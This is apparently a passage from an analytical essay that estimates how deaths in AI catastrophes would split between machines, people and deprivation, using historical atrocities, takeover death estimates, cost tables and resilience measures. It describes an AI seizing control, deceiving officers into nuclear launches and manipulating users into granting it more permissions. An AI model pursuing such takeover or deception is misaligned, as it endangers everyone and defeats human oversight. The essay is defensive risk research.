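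In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts from different sides of the dispute how much climate had influenced the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts estimated that it had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of that risk. They ranked poverty, weak government and recent fighting as more important.

Heat can make people short-tempered without affecting the harvest, so even a firm link between climate and conflict wouldn't prove that scarcity causes violence. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to isolate the effect of income in 41 African countries. They used changes in rainfall to identify economic downturns that fighting had not caused. A drop of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half.

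Antonio Ciccone disputed that result in 2011. Rainfall can drop from one year to the next because this year was dry or because last year was unusually wet. When he looked at the amount of rain rather than the change from the year before, he found no reliable sign that drought led to conflict.

The evidence linking food prices to riots is more consistent than the evidence linking them to wars. Marc Bellemare studied monthly data from 1990 to 2011 and concluded that higher food prices increased social unrest, while volatility did not. The effect on armed conflict depends on who grows the food. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke found that higher prices in African farming areas reduced fighting over territory, because farmers had more to gain from staying on their land. But higher prices also increased raids on harvests and stores, because the food was worth more to anyone who had to buy it.

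Hungry people may also be too weak or too well policed to fight. Amartya Sen, an economist who studied famines, pointed out that people in Bengal starved to death in 1943 outside well-stocked food shops that the state protected.

Unemployment doesn't reliably lead to rebellion either. Eli Berman and colleagues, in *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found fewer attacks on the government and its allies where unemployment was higher. Perhaps soldiers could buy information more cheaply from poor people, or perhaps checkpoints reduced violence but also damaged local business.

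Government spending cuts can provoke unrest even in rich countries. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that demonstrations, riots, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe between 1919 and 2008 were more common when governments cut spending, while tax rises had little effect. Much of that unrest was peaceful, though, and governments often make cuts in years when other problems could also be causing unrest.

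Murders in the United States have not consistently risen with economic hardship in recent decades. Unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent between late 2007 and late 2009, but the number of murders fell. In 2020 murders rose by nearly 30 percent, although emergency payments had reduced poverty. A forecast based on hardship alone would have been wrong about both periods, though national totals are not enough to identify the causes.

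Hardship therefore seems to make unrest, and sometimes war, somewhat more likely, but other conditions can easily outweigh it. All these studies cover shocks far smaller than a year without electricity, so applying their percentages to a disaster of that size would be a guess that could be too low or too high.

### Jobs lost to AI so far

If AI replaces a million workers and does their jobs well, the economy still produces the goods and services they used to provide. A government could tax the companies and pay the workers, so they could still buy food. In a blackout, however, a government can't redistribute diesel that hasn't been delivered. The danger from unemployment therefore depends heavily on whether the people who gain from AI are willing to share, or can be made to.

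By late 2026 AI had not put enough people out of work to test the argument. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement in the United States, but they did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This doesn't mean 19 percent were unemployed, because some may have found other work or gone back to university.

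An older case shows that machines which replace workers can provoke unrest. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England rioted in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. They wanted higher wages and the removal of threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to locate these machines and found that riots were much more likely in those places. They also used soil suited to wheat to predict where the machines would spread, and found that this soil predicted the riots too.

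The rioters broke machines and burned hayricks, but they are not known to have killed anyone. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds more to Australia. The machines helped cause serious unrest, but the authorities did nearly all the killing, and the number of deaths was far below that of a catastrophe.

News outlets have reported attacks connected with AI, but the motives vary. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty driverless Waymo taxi. Protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during demonstrations against immigration raids. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Investigators linked the suspect to writings that warned of human extinction. None of these attacks killed anyone or was clearly about a lost job, and three attacks with different backgrounds aren't evidence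 of a trend.

### What turns unrest into mass killing

In the invented grid failure, people killed 100 others during looting. Looters with pistols would find it hard to kill 100,000, because most want goods and go home once they have some. Killing that many people usually takes organised groups who keep killing for days, a government that joins in or can't stop them, and a story about why the victims deserve it.

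These conditions occurred together after an earthquake struck the Tokyo region on 1 September 1923. The earthquake killed 105,000 people, according to *'It hurts my heart'* (Balmer and Guidi, 2023). False rumours then spread that Koreans were poisoning wells and setting fires, and mobs armed with swords, iron bars and bamboo sticks murdered thousands of them. Historians say soldiers with machine guns took part. Some police officers protected Koreans, while others handed them to the mobs.

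The mobs that formed after the Great Kantō earthquake picked their victims by nationality, not by who had food or water, so shortage can't explain whom they chose. Japan had ruled Korea since 1910, and hostility towards Koreans was already strong. *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* (2022) examines the violence partly as a staged event and describes an organised battle cry in front of the Imperial Palace on the night after the earthquake. According to *Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake*, studies done decades later by Japan's police and Self-Defense Agency concluded that misinformation would quite likely lead to vigilante violence again after a similar earthquake.

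This massacre is the most serious exception to the reassuring research on disasters. An AI failure that cut off reliable news could leave people just as dependent on rumour, and a working AI could produce rumours with convincing photographs. But many of the soldiers and policemen who could have protected the victims in 1923 chose not to.

Organisation mattered even more in Rwanda, where at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, died in about 100 days in 1994. The country was poor and short of land, and coffee prices had collapsed. Neighbouring Tanzania also depended on coffee but had no genocide. In Rwanda, the army, the presidential guard, party militias and local officials organised the killing and used roadblocks to find people trying to escape.

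During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill Tutsi. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive its signal with villages where hills blocked it. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of the participation in the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators. His estimate implies that about 90 percent of the participation would have happened without the broadcasts.

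### Myanmar and Facebook's ranking system

Myanmar is the hardest case to classify because an AI system may have played a part like the radio station's. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers and local civilians burned villages, raped women and shot people as they fled. More than 700,000 people escaped to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

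For many people in Myanmar at the time, Facebook was practically the whole internet. Its software chose what to show each user by predicting which posts that person would react to. Angry or frightening posts often get many comments, so a system built to increase reactions can spread hatred without anyone intending it. Human reviewers offered little protection. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people checking posts for the company could speak Burmese.

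People wrote the Facebook posts, and many of them worked for Myanmar's army. In 2018 the New York Times reported that as many as 700 military personnel had taken part in a covert campaign, using pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects. UN investigators later traced 43 such pages to the military. The UN fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful tool for people spreading hatred, and said the company's response was slow and ineffective. But the mission called for the prosecution of the generals, whose troops did the killing. It also asked for an independent study of how far the posts had led to violence, which it couldn't determine itself.

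Amnesty International blamed the software more directly in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that its parent company, Meta, contributed substantially to the atrocities. According to an internal company document that Amnesty cited, more than 70 percent of the views of a video of Wirathu, a monk known for attacking Muslims, came from automatic recommendations. This is good evidence of what the system could do, but the video was from 2020, three years after the massacres. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

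The army had also driven out the Rohingya before Facebook existed. About 200,000 fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. Facebook's ranking system could still have made the 2017 campaign deadlier, by leading more civilians to join in or the army to expect public approval.

People did all the killing. If responsibility depends on intent, it lies with the commanders and those who carried out their orders, since the software had no intent to hurt anyone. The share of deaths that would not have happened without Facebook's ranking system could be anything from almost none to a large part. To narrow that range, researchers would need Facebook's records of who saw which posts, and places that were similar except for what the software had shown people. Yanagizawa-Drott could make such a comparison in Rwanda because hills had blocked the radio signal in some areas. No comparable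 estimate seems to exist for Myanmar.

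## Estimating the shares

No published estimate appears to separate the deaths that machines would cause in an AI catastrophe from those that people would cause. Researchers have estimated how likely various catastrophes are, how many people a takeover would kill, and how much a loss of control over AI would cost in dollars. None of these figures converts directly into a share of deaths, although some limit what the share could be.

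### Dividing up the catastrophes

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The researchers then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it. In two of the five, people do the harm deliberately, either in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI or by misusing AI in some other way.

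According to a summary of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 of the 135 researchers who received the survey replied. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 percent for "other".

The medians for war and misuse add up to 20 to 25 percent, but this is an unreliable estimate of the share of harm people would be responsible for. Medians don't have to add up to 100 percent, and these six add up to between 70 and 82.5. Individual answers also varied greatly, and the percentages are shares of catastrophes, not deaths.

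One AI safety researcher's guesses come closer to dividing deaths between machines and humans. He gave an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a 9 percent chance that most die for other reasons connected with the arrival of powerful AI, such as more destructive war or terrorism. By his numbers, if most humans die for one of these reasons, the chance that it was a takeover is 11/20, or 55 percent.

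That still divides catastrophes by how they start. People might do some of the killing in a takeover, machines might do some of it in a war, and hunger could kill many people in both. "Most humans" could also mean anything from just over half to everyone, so the two kinds of catastrophe may have very different death tolls.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

In the Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and about 50 percent of people will die on average. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but he explains more of his reasoning than most people who offer such numbers.

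| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | People killed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| AI's wish to kill people | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% | about 25% |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 percent chance that AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He sees a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is in a hurry. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. He then raises the chance of survival a little because the motive might be much stronger, or the AI might not want to industrialise quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

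Extinction therefore contributes 15 percentage points to the average death toll from industry. Cases where a large fraction of people die but some survive contribute about 7 more, and cases with fewer deaths add about another 7, for a total of about 30.

He gives an AI that actively wants people dead an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths, including a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. Deaths from the takeover itself are harder to estimate, because it could kill most people or almost nobody. He estimates an average of 25 percent, partly because human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Commenters objected that coup leaders limit the killing because they want subjects and trading partners, which an AI may not need.

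The three chances of extinction add up to slightly less than 25 percent, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die. That adds 0.75 × 35, or about 26 points, to the 25 from extinction, for a total of around 50 percent. He doesn't show how he gets the 35 percent, but treating the causes as independent gives a similar answer. On his figures, if there is no extinction, industry kills about 16 percent of people, the takeover about 21 percent and the wish to kill perhaps 3 percent. Together, they would kill about 36 percent.

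In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to maybe 35 percent. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25 percent. He didn't recalculate the overall chance of extinction, but it would rise to about a third if this second estimate refers to industry alone, as the comparison with his earlier figures suggests.

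His estimate also depends heavily on the possibility that others, such as aliens, would offer the AI something in return for sparing people. In the same discussion he put the chance that the AI would itself care enough to spare people at about 35 percent, and the chance that others would make it worthwhile at about 75 percent, provided that the AI cares about such deals. Giving these trades no weight would lower the 85 percent at the start of the calculation to 35 percent, and industrial expansion would then kill a large fraction of humanity in most takeovers.

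One commenter never knew how seriously to take such percentages and doubted that we know enough to put a number on the question. The figures are one person's guesses, and multiplying them together doesn't make them more reliable. But showing the working lets readers find the step they disagree with.

### Where people could do the killing in a takeover

Deaths from industrial expansion count as machine-inflicted, and an AI that aims to kill people could use its own machines once it has all the power. The share of deaths inflicted by humans could be highest during the takeover, because the AI may still need human allies or have armed opponents.

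We can use Greenblatt's numbers to put bounds on the human share. The takeover kills 25 percent of people in the 85 percent of cases where industry doesn't cause extinction, which comes to about 21 of his 50 points. The human share would be zero if machines did all the killing, and about two fifths if people did all of the killing in those cases. It could reach half if people also did the killing during takeovers that industry later turns into extinctions. Greenblatt doesn't say where in that range the share falls.

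A commenter on the Redwood Research notes described one way the human share could be large. An AI with enough working robots and factories to rebuild could start a nuclear war, because the weapons are deadlier to people than to machines. It could break into the launch software or use fake messages to trick people into launching the missiles. The same missiles might hit the same cities either way, but the direct deaths would count toward the machine share if the AI launched them and toward the human share if deceived officers did.

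Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than 25 percent of people, with under a billion killed directly. He saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. His figure is well below the climate modellers' estimate that 5.3 billion people could be without food. The commenter largely accepted Greenblatt's figure and added that an AI with advanced technology could reduce the famine if that were one of its goals.

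### Nearly everyone or almost nobody

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects superintelligence to kill either almost everyone or very few people. The critic gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent die. If AI takes over, the critic expects about 89 percent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent.

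The critic doesn't explain how the 89 percent follows from the other figures, but one reading fits. If every takeover kills more than 1 percent of people, takeovers make up 29 + 8 = 37 percent of cases. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the expected toll across all cases is 29 + 4 = 33 percent of humanity, and 33/37 is 89 percent. On this reading, there are no nearly bloodless takeovers, though Greenblatt thinks they are possible. If 10 of the critic's 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the expected toll in a takeover would fall to 33/47, or 70 percent. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which events count as takeovers.

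The critic mainly argues that people would fight back. For industry to kill billions of people by accident, the AI would have to take away all their power almost at once. It would also have to care enough about people to avoid killing them during the takeover, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them afterwards. The critic finds that combination unlikely. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them.

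This argument is strong for a takeover that leaves people with armies and factories. It is weaker if the AI already holds effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, because the AI would then have little reason to kill everyone over a hopeless rebellion. It could put the rebels in the shelters with everyone else.

The critic also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep most patients alive in an epidemic until they run out of beds or medicine, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if it loses, massacres may follow. Power grids and supply chains protect people similarly, so losing several of these defences together could be far worse than losing one.

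In a third argument, the critic compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. A crash kills about half the passengers only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. The critic thinks an AI's abilities and intentions are just as unlikely to fall within the narrow range that would kill half of humanity.

But passengers all hit the ground together, while people live in millions of different places, some much harder to reach than others. Large populations do sometimes suffer losses in the middle of the range. The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 percent of Europeans, though it didn't search for survivors, as an AI might. The comparison also doesn't work as an objection to Greenblatt's 50 percent, because that figure is an average over very different outcomes and doesn't mean he expects half of humanity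 to die in any particular takeover.

Finally, the critic doubts that a rogue AI would rationally weigh what it would give up by sparing people. The critic says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. A future system might therefore kill people even at great risk to itself. This is a fair warning about arguments that an AI would spare people because doing so would take only a billionth of its resources, though a confused AI might also be easier to stop.

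The critic's forecast doesn't directly address who would do the killing, but the arguments bear on it. People who fight back might bomb data centres in cities or kill those who side with the machines. When hospitals and supply chains collapse, many people die of deprivation. But for the toll to reach nearly everyone, someone or something would have to find the scattered survivors in hiding, and machines could keep looking for them after human society had broken down. On my reading of the figures, the middle group accounts for only about 4 of the 33 points, so even if machines killed no one in those cases, the overall share would not change much.

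Greenblatt and the critic agree that their disagreement shouldn't change most people's actions, since a takeover would be terrible on either estimate.

### What a loss of control would cost

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used as a rough measure of how severe and how lasting each scenario would be.

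| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of total world wealth and an older estimate based on the value of lives |
| AI releases a pandemic | $120 trillion | 25 to 35 percent of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life |
| Economic collapse after people shut down automated companies | $16.7 trillion | World output falls as it did in the Great Depression |
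| AI helps terrorists to release a pandemic | $14.4 trillion | The cost of Covid-19 |
| AI security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| AI triggers a conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | Lost trade in a conflict over Taiwan |
| AI causes long blackouts in America and Europe | $2.26 trillion | 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand unmet for three months |

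The other two scenarios, a theft from banks and an email assistant that makes people anxious, cost only a few billion dollars each.

The table's figure for an AI-released pandemic is about 22 times its figure for an AI-triggered conflict, but this ratio doesn't show how much worse the pandemic would be, because the pandemic figure includes only deaths and the conflict figure includes only lost trade. In the conflict scenario, an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and skirmishes follow. Stix and colleagues say their estimate for this scenario is probably too low because it leaves out the direct costs of fighting. At $50,000 a life, adding 110 million deaths would double the conflict estimate.

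The two pandemics show another problem. The one released by an AI costs more than the one released by terrorists because Stix and colleagues based them on different historical pandemics. One is described as causing a significant number of deaths, so they based its death toll on the Black Death. The other is described as throwing the world "into chaos", so they based its cost on Covid-19. If they had swapped the comparisons, the terrorists' pandemic would have been the more expensive one, so the difference isn't evidence that machines are deadlier than people.

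The prices of extinction and the pandemic aren't fully consistent either. Eight billion lives at $50,000 each come to $400 trillion, but the older estimate used for extinction was $600 trillion.

Stix and colleagues group scenarios by outcome, not by who acts, and they give no probabilities. They also warn that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 because its cost is easy to calculate. The table serves its purpose, which is to separate a disaster that costs billions from one that costs hundreds of trillions. Calculating expected deaths would require a probability and a death toll for each scenario, with each toll split by cause.

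### Most deaths and most catastrophes

An invented model shows how such a calculation would work. Every number in it is made up. Suppose that only three catastrophes are possible over some period and that no two of them happen together:

- **Takeover:** a 1 percent chance that AI takes over and kills all 8 billion people, with every death machine-inflicted.
- **Nuclear war:** a 1 percent chance that AI sets off a war that kills 2 billion people, 20 percent of them in the conflict and 80 percent through deprivation.
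- **Infrastructure failure:** a 10 percent chance that an AI failure kills 10 million people, 10 percent of them through violence between people and 90 percent through deprivation.

Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives the expected deaths, in millions:

| Catastrophe | Machine-inflicted | Killed by people | Deprivation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
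| Nuclear war | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All three | 80 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 101 |

Machines inflict 80 million of the 101 million expected deaths, or 79 percent. Deprivation accounts for about 17 percent and killings by people for 4 percent. But takeover accounts for only 1 of the 12 percentage points of total risk, so machines inflict deaths in one catastrophe in twelve. In ten of the other eleven, infrastructure fails and most victims die of hunger, cold or disease.

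In this model, machines would cause most of the expected deaths but would kill nobody in most AI catastrophes. Two people could therefore use the model and give opposite answers without either making a mistake. Averaging the machine share across the twelve catastrophes gives about 8 percent, because a failure that kills 10 million people then counts as much as the extinction of humanity.

The expected total of 101 million deaths can also mislead, because none of the three catastrophes would kill that number of people. There is an 88 percent chance that none of them happens. If one does, it is most likely the infrastructure failure, which would kill about a tenth of the expected total.

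The machine share depends mainly on the probability of a takeover, which is also the number people know least about. If that probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, expected deaths from takeover fall from 80 million to 8 million, and total expected deaths fall to 29 million. The machine share drops to about 28 percent, and deprivation becomes the largest cause at 58 percent. Machines account for half of expected deaths when the probability of a takeover is about 0.26 percent, or 1 in 380, and few people could claim to know whether the real probability is higher or lower than that.

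In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used comparable past events as a starting point for estimating such probabilities. He looked at how often new inventions, defective products and known threats such as asteroids cause disasters, and at what happened to other species when a newly capable one appeared. The average chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 was between about 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on how he combined the comparisons. The full range was from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and doesn't recommend treating the results as final.

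Putting his averages into the invented model, with everything else unchanged, gives very different shares:

| Chance of takeover | Machine-inflicted | Killed by people | Deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| 0.03% | 10% | 18% | 72% |

The comparisons Freitas-Groff chose matter as much as how he combined them. The threats to humanity he considered, such as asteroids and supernovae, have at most a 0.056 percent chance of causing extinction within fifty years. But in one of his comparisons with other species, up to 67 percent of species died out after a more capable one arrived. Thinking of AI as a new species therefore leads to a much larger estimate of the machine share than thinking of it as another dangerous event.

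The model's assumption that machines do all the killing in a takeover also matters. If a takeover again has a 1 percent chance of happening but kills half of humanity, as in Greenblatt's average, expected deaths from takeover fall to 40 million, and machines inflict 66 percent of the new total of 61 million. If people also do two fifths of that killing, machines inflict 39 percent of all the expected deaths, people 33 percent and deprivation 28 percent. No cause then accounts for most of the deaths, although the probability of each catastrophe hasn't changed from the start.

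## What the division of harm means for threat modelling

A government has to decide where to put its generators whether deprivation accounts for 17 percent of expected deaths or 72 percent. That decision requires threat modelling in the broad sense, which means setting out the steps between an AI failure and a death, then looking for a step that people could stop. The kinds of harm matter here because each results from a different series of steps, so a measure that prevents one kind may have no effect on another.

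### From hazard to consequence

Chin builds each chain from three terms that safety engineers use. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances that releases it, and a consequence is what follows. In the winter grid failure, the hazard is an AI controller that can switch power lines, the event is the controller disconnecting healthy lines, and the consequence is people dying of cold. Testing the software update would be an upstream measure because it acts early in the chain, while opening heated halls would be a downstream measure.

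Chin applies the same terms to much larger dangers.

| Pathway | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | AI with superintelligent capabilities | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Geopolitical risk | Destabilised relations between states | Almost any trigger | International conflict and wars |

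In the gradual pathway, companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. Chin thinks it would be difficult to intervene early because most people want capable AI. The measures therefore have to come later, and they involve managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

Chin lists the consequence as a loss of autonomy, so an analyst who wants to count deaths has to add steps. A family without an income may go hungry, which could end in a deprivation death. Its members may also join a riot and be shot, which would be induced conflict. Income support could interrupt both chains, but restraint by the police would help only with the second.

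For sudden loss of control, Chin mainly proposes measures that act early in the pathway, such as halting development when models get dangerously good at automating research. The steps in that pathway come from a work of fiction. Chin notes that people who worry about this outcome rarely describe the physical steps, because they expect a catastrophe by default once a superintelligence exists.

In the geopolitical pathway, a race to develop AI raises tensions until an unexpected trigger starts a war. The measures for this pathway involve diplomacy more than software. Each pathway is one possible scenario, and Chin doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

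### Harm without an attacker

Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity, where it implies an attacker. Many AI harms have no attacker. An analyst who looked for one in the winter grid failure might protect the controller against hackers and never test the update that broke it.

Whether an AI is malfunctioning or trying to take control affects which defences work. If one route to control is blocked, a misaligned AI may try another. A malfunction doesn't adapt to repairs, so engineers can fix the most common faults first and expect fewer deaths.

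People who react to a disaster are a third case. Unlike a faulty relay, a government that bans food exports after a bad harvest is responding to events, but it isn't trying to defeat anyone's safety plan. Other governments might change its decision by promising to keep trading.

Users can also be the attackers. In that case, making the system more obedient would not help, so the company would have to limit who can use it or what it will help with.

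### Where the published frameworks stop

The companies that develop the most capable models mostly start their threat modelling from what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Chin writes that these frameworks generally include tests of particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

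OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. However, its thresholds were based on a model's abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and didn't take into account how many hospital beds there were or whether people would flee. Meta's framework of February 2025 worked back from catastrophic outcomes to the model, but those outcomes were still attacks. Companies often revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

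People appear in these chains mainly as attackers who use the model. The tests usually don't cover what everyone else does after the attack. This is reasonable for a company, which can test its own model but not a city's water pumps or how a foreign general would react. Others then have to study those later steps, and Chin finds that risk management is less mature after a model leaves its developer.

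The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in its final version of July 2025, specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that this can be reversible, while Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under either definition, people can lose control of a model before anyone has died.

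The four risks the Code names include manipulation, which works only if people change their beliefs or behaviour, and cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. War between states and unrest after job losses aren't on the list, although the Code also asks companies to look for other systemic risks.

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, allows for a longer chain of causes once something has gone wrong. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or certain other harms. That wording could cover a patient who dies because an AI failure closed his dialysis clinic.

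Bengio and colleagues cover more of what happens afterwards in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the chapter on jobs, they follow the effects of automation as far as employment, wages and inequality. In the chapter on loss of control, they report that some experts consider extinction plausible, but they don't trace how people would die. They list a lack of detailed threat modelling, mainly of future capabilities and behaviour, among the gaps in the evidence.

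The chapter on resilience starts from the possibility that safeguards fail. It groups measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt before the next one. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA helps a society resist a biological attack, and keeping hospitals running during an attack helps absorb it.

Measuring resilience also requires some threat modelling. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing what to measure partly by working out the causal chains that could lead to each shock. A country could have excellent defences against false news but no spare transformers for its power grid, so a single "resilience" score might reassure people about a disaster the country isn't prepared for.

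### Measures for each kind of harm

The following table matches some common proposals to the kinds of harm they would mainly reduce.

| Measure | Harm it mainly reduces | Does it help if AI isn't the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what AI can physically control | Machine-inflicted harm | Sometimes |
| Checks before people act on machine advice | Harm through people | Yes, against forged orders or faulty sensors |
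| Crisis communication between states | Induced conflict | Yes |
| Food stocks, manual backups and repair capacity | Deprivation deaths | Yes |
| Income support | Deprivation deaths and induced conflict | Yes, if there is food to buy |
| Trusted public information | Deprivation deaths and induced conflict | Yes |

Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the settings in which people use an AI system, its means of affecting the world, and the actions it is allowed to take. It should get only the permissions it needs for its task. They warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.

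A physical barrier is harder to defeat by persuasion. Before electricians work on a line, they can padlock its switch in the open position and keep the key. This lock would have saved the two repair workers whom the grid controller killed, and it would protect equally well against a hacker or a careless colleague.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes similar barriers on a larger scale. Robots' hardware would require regular cryptographic authorisation from people, and people could shut down power stations by hand whatever the software did. People wouldn't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they could rely on physical and mathematical limits that it couldn't get around. But a robot that stops whenever its authorisation lapses may also stop in a network failure, which would be dangerous if it were bringing oxygen to a patient.

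Checks on machine advice work best when they use a separate source. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Calling a colleague on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. For military use, Sienicki and Sienicki want safeguards that leave people enough time to verify and deliberate before an irreversible action.

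Crisis communication helps when governments misunderstand each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to get through, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to investigate, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A direct line would do little to stop a government that had chosen to bomb a rival's data centres.

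Switzerland requires companies to keep enough staple food in reserve to last roughly three or four months. Those reserves would outlast most power cuts, but they would run out early in the decade of darkness that some scientists expect after a large nuclear war. Using them also requires working mills and lorries. Manual switches are useful only if workers still practise using them. American power companies share spare transformers, which could shorten repairs after a storm, a cyberattack or an AI failure.

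Some evidence from outside AI suggests that income support can reduce violence. In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), Thiemo Fetzer studied an Indian scheme that offers rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Before the scheme, insurgent violence tended to increase after a poor monsoon. Once the scheme began, that link was much weaker. But farm workers in an area with an existing insurgency may not behave like office workers replaced by software.

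Trusted information is useful in nearly every kind of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that unreliable emergency messages can obstruct the response to power cuts, military crises and pandemics. In 2024 Sweden sent households a brochure telling them that any claim that the country had stopped resisting an attack would be false. That warning would make it harder for an AI to deceive people with a forged announcement of surrender.

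The measures in the last four rows help no matter what starts the disaster, so they are worth having even if the analyst has guessed the wrong starting event. It is unclear how much they would help after an AI failure, because Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context.

### Prevention or resilience

A controller that never failed would have saved all 1,000 people in the winter grid failure. Safety engineers could therefore reasonably work on the controller and leave others to work out how the deaths divide between machines and humans.

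In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt doubts that people should change what they do if they come to think a takeover would kill 25 percent of people on average instead of 90 percent. But his point is about the total death toll after a takeover, so it doesn't imply that the causes of death are unimportant in smaller catastrophes.

The main reply is that prevention can fail. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, even if researchers had solved alignment. Stix and colleagues therefore want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, as well as better testing and monitoring.

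*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult. It notes that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for and that there are gaps in putting plans into practice.

A simple formula shows how prevention and resilience combine:

expected deaths = chance of failure × deaths without protection × (1 − share of those deaths that resilience prevents)

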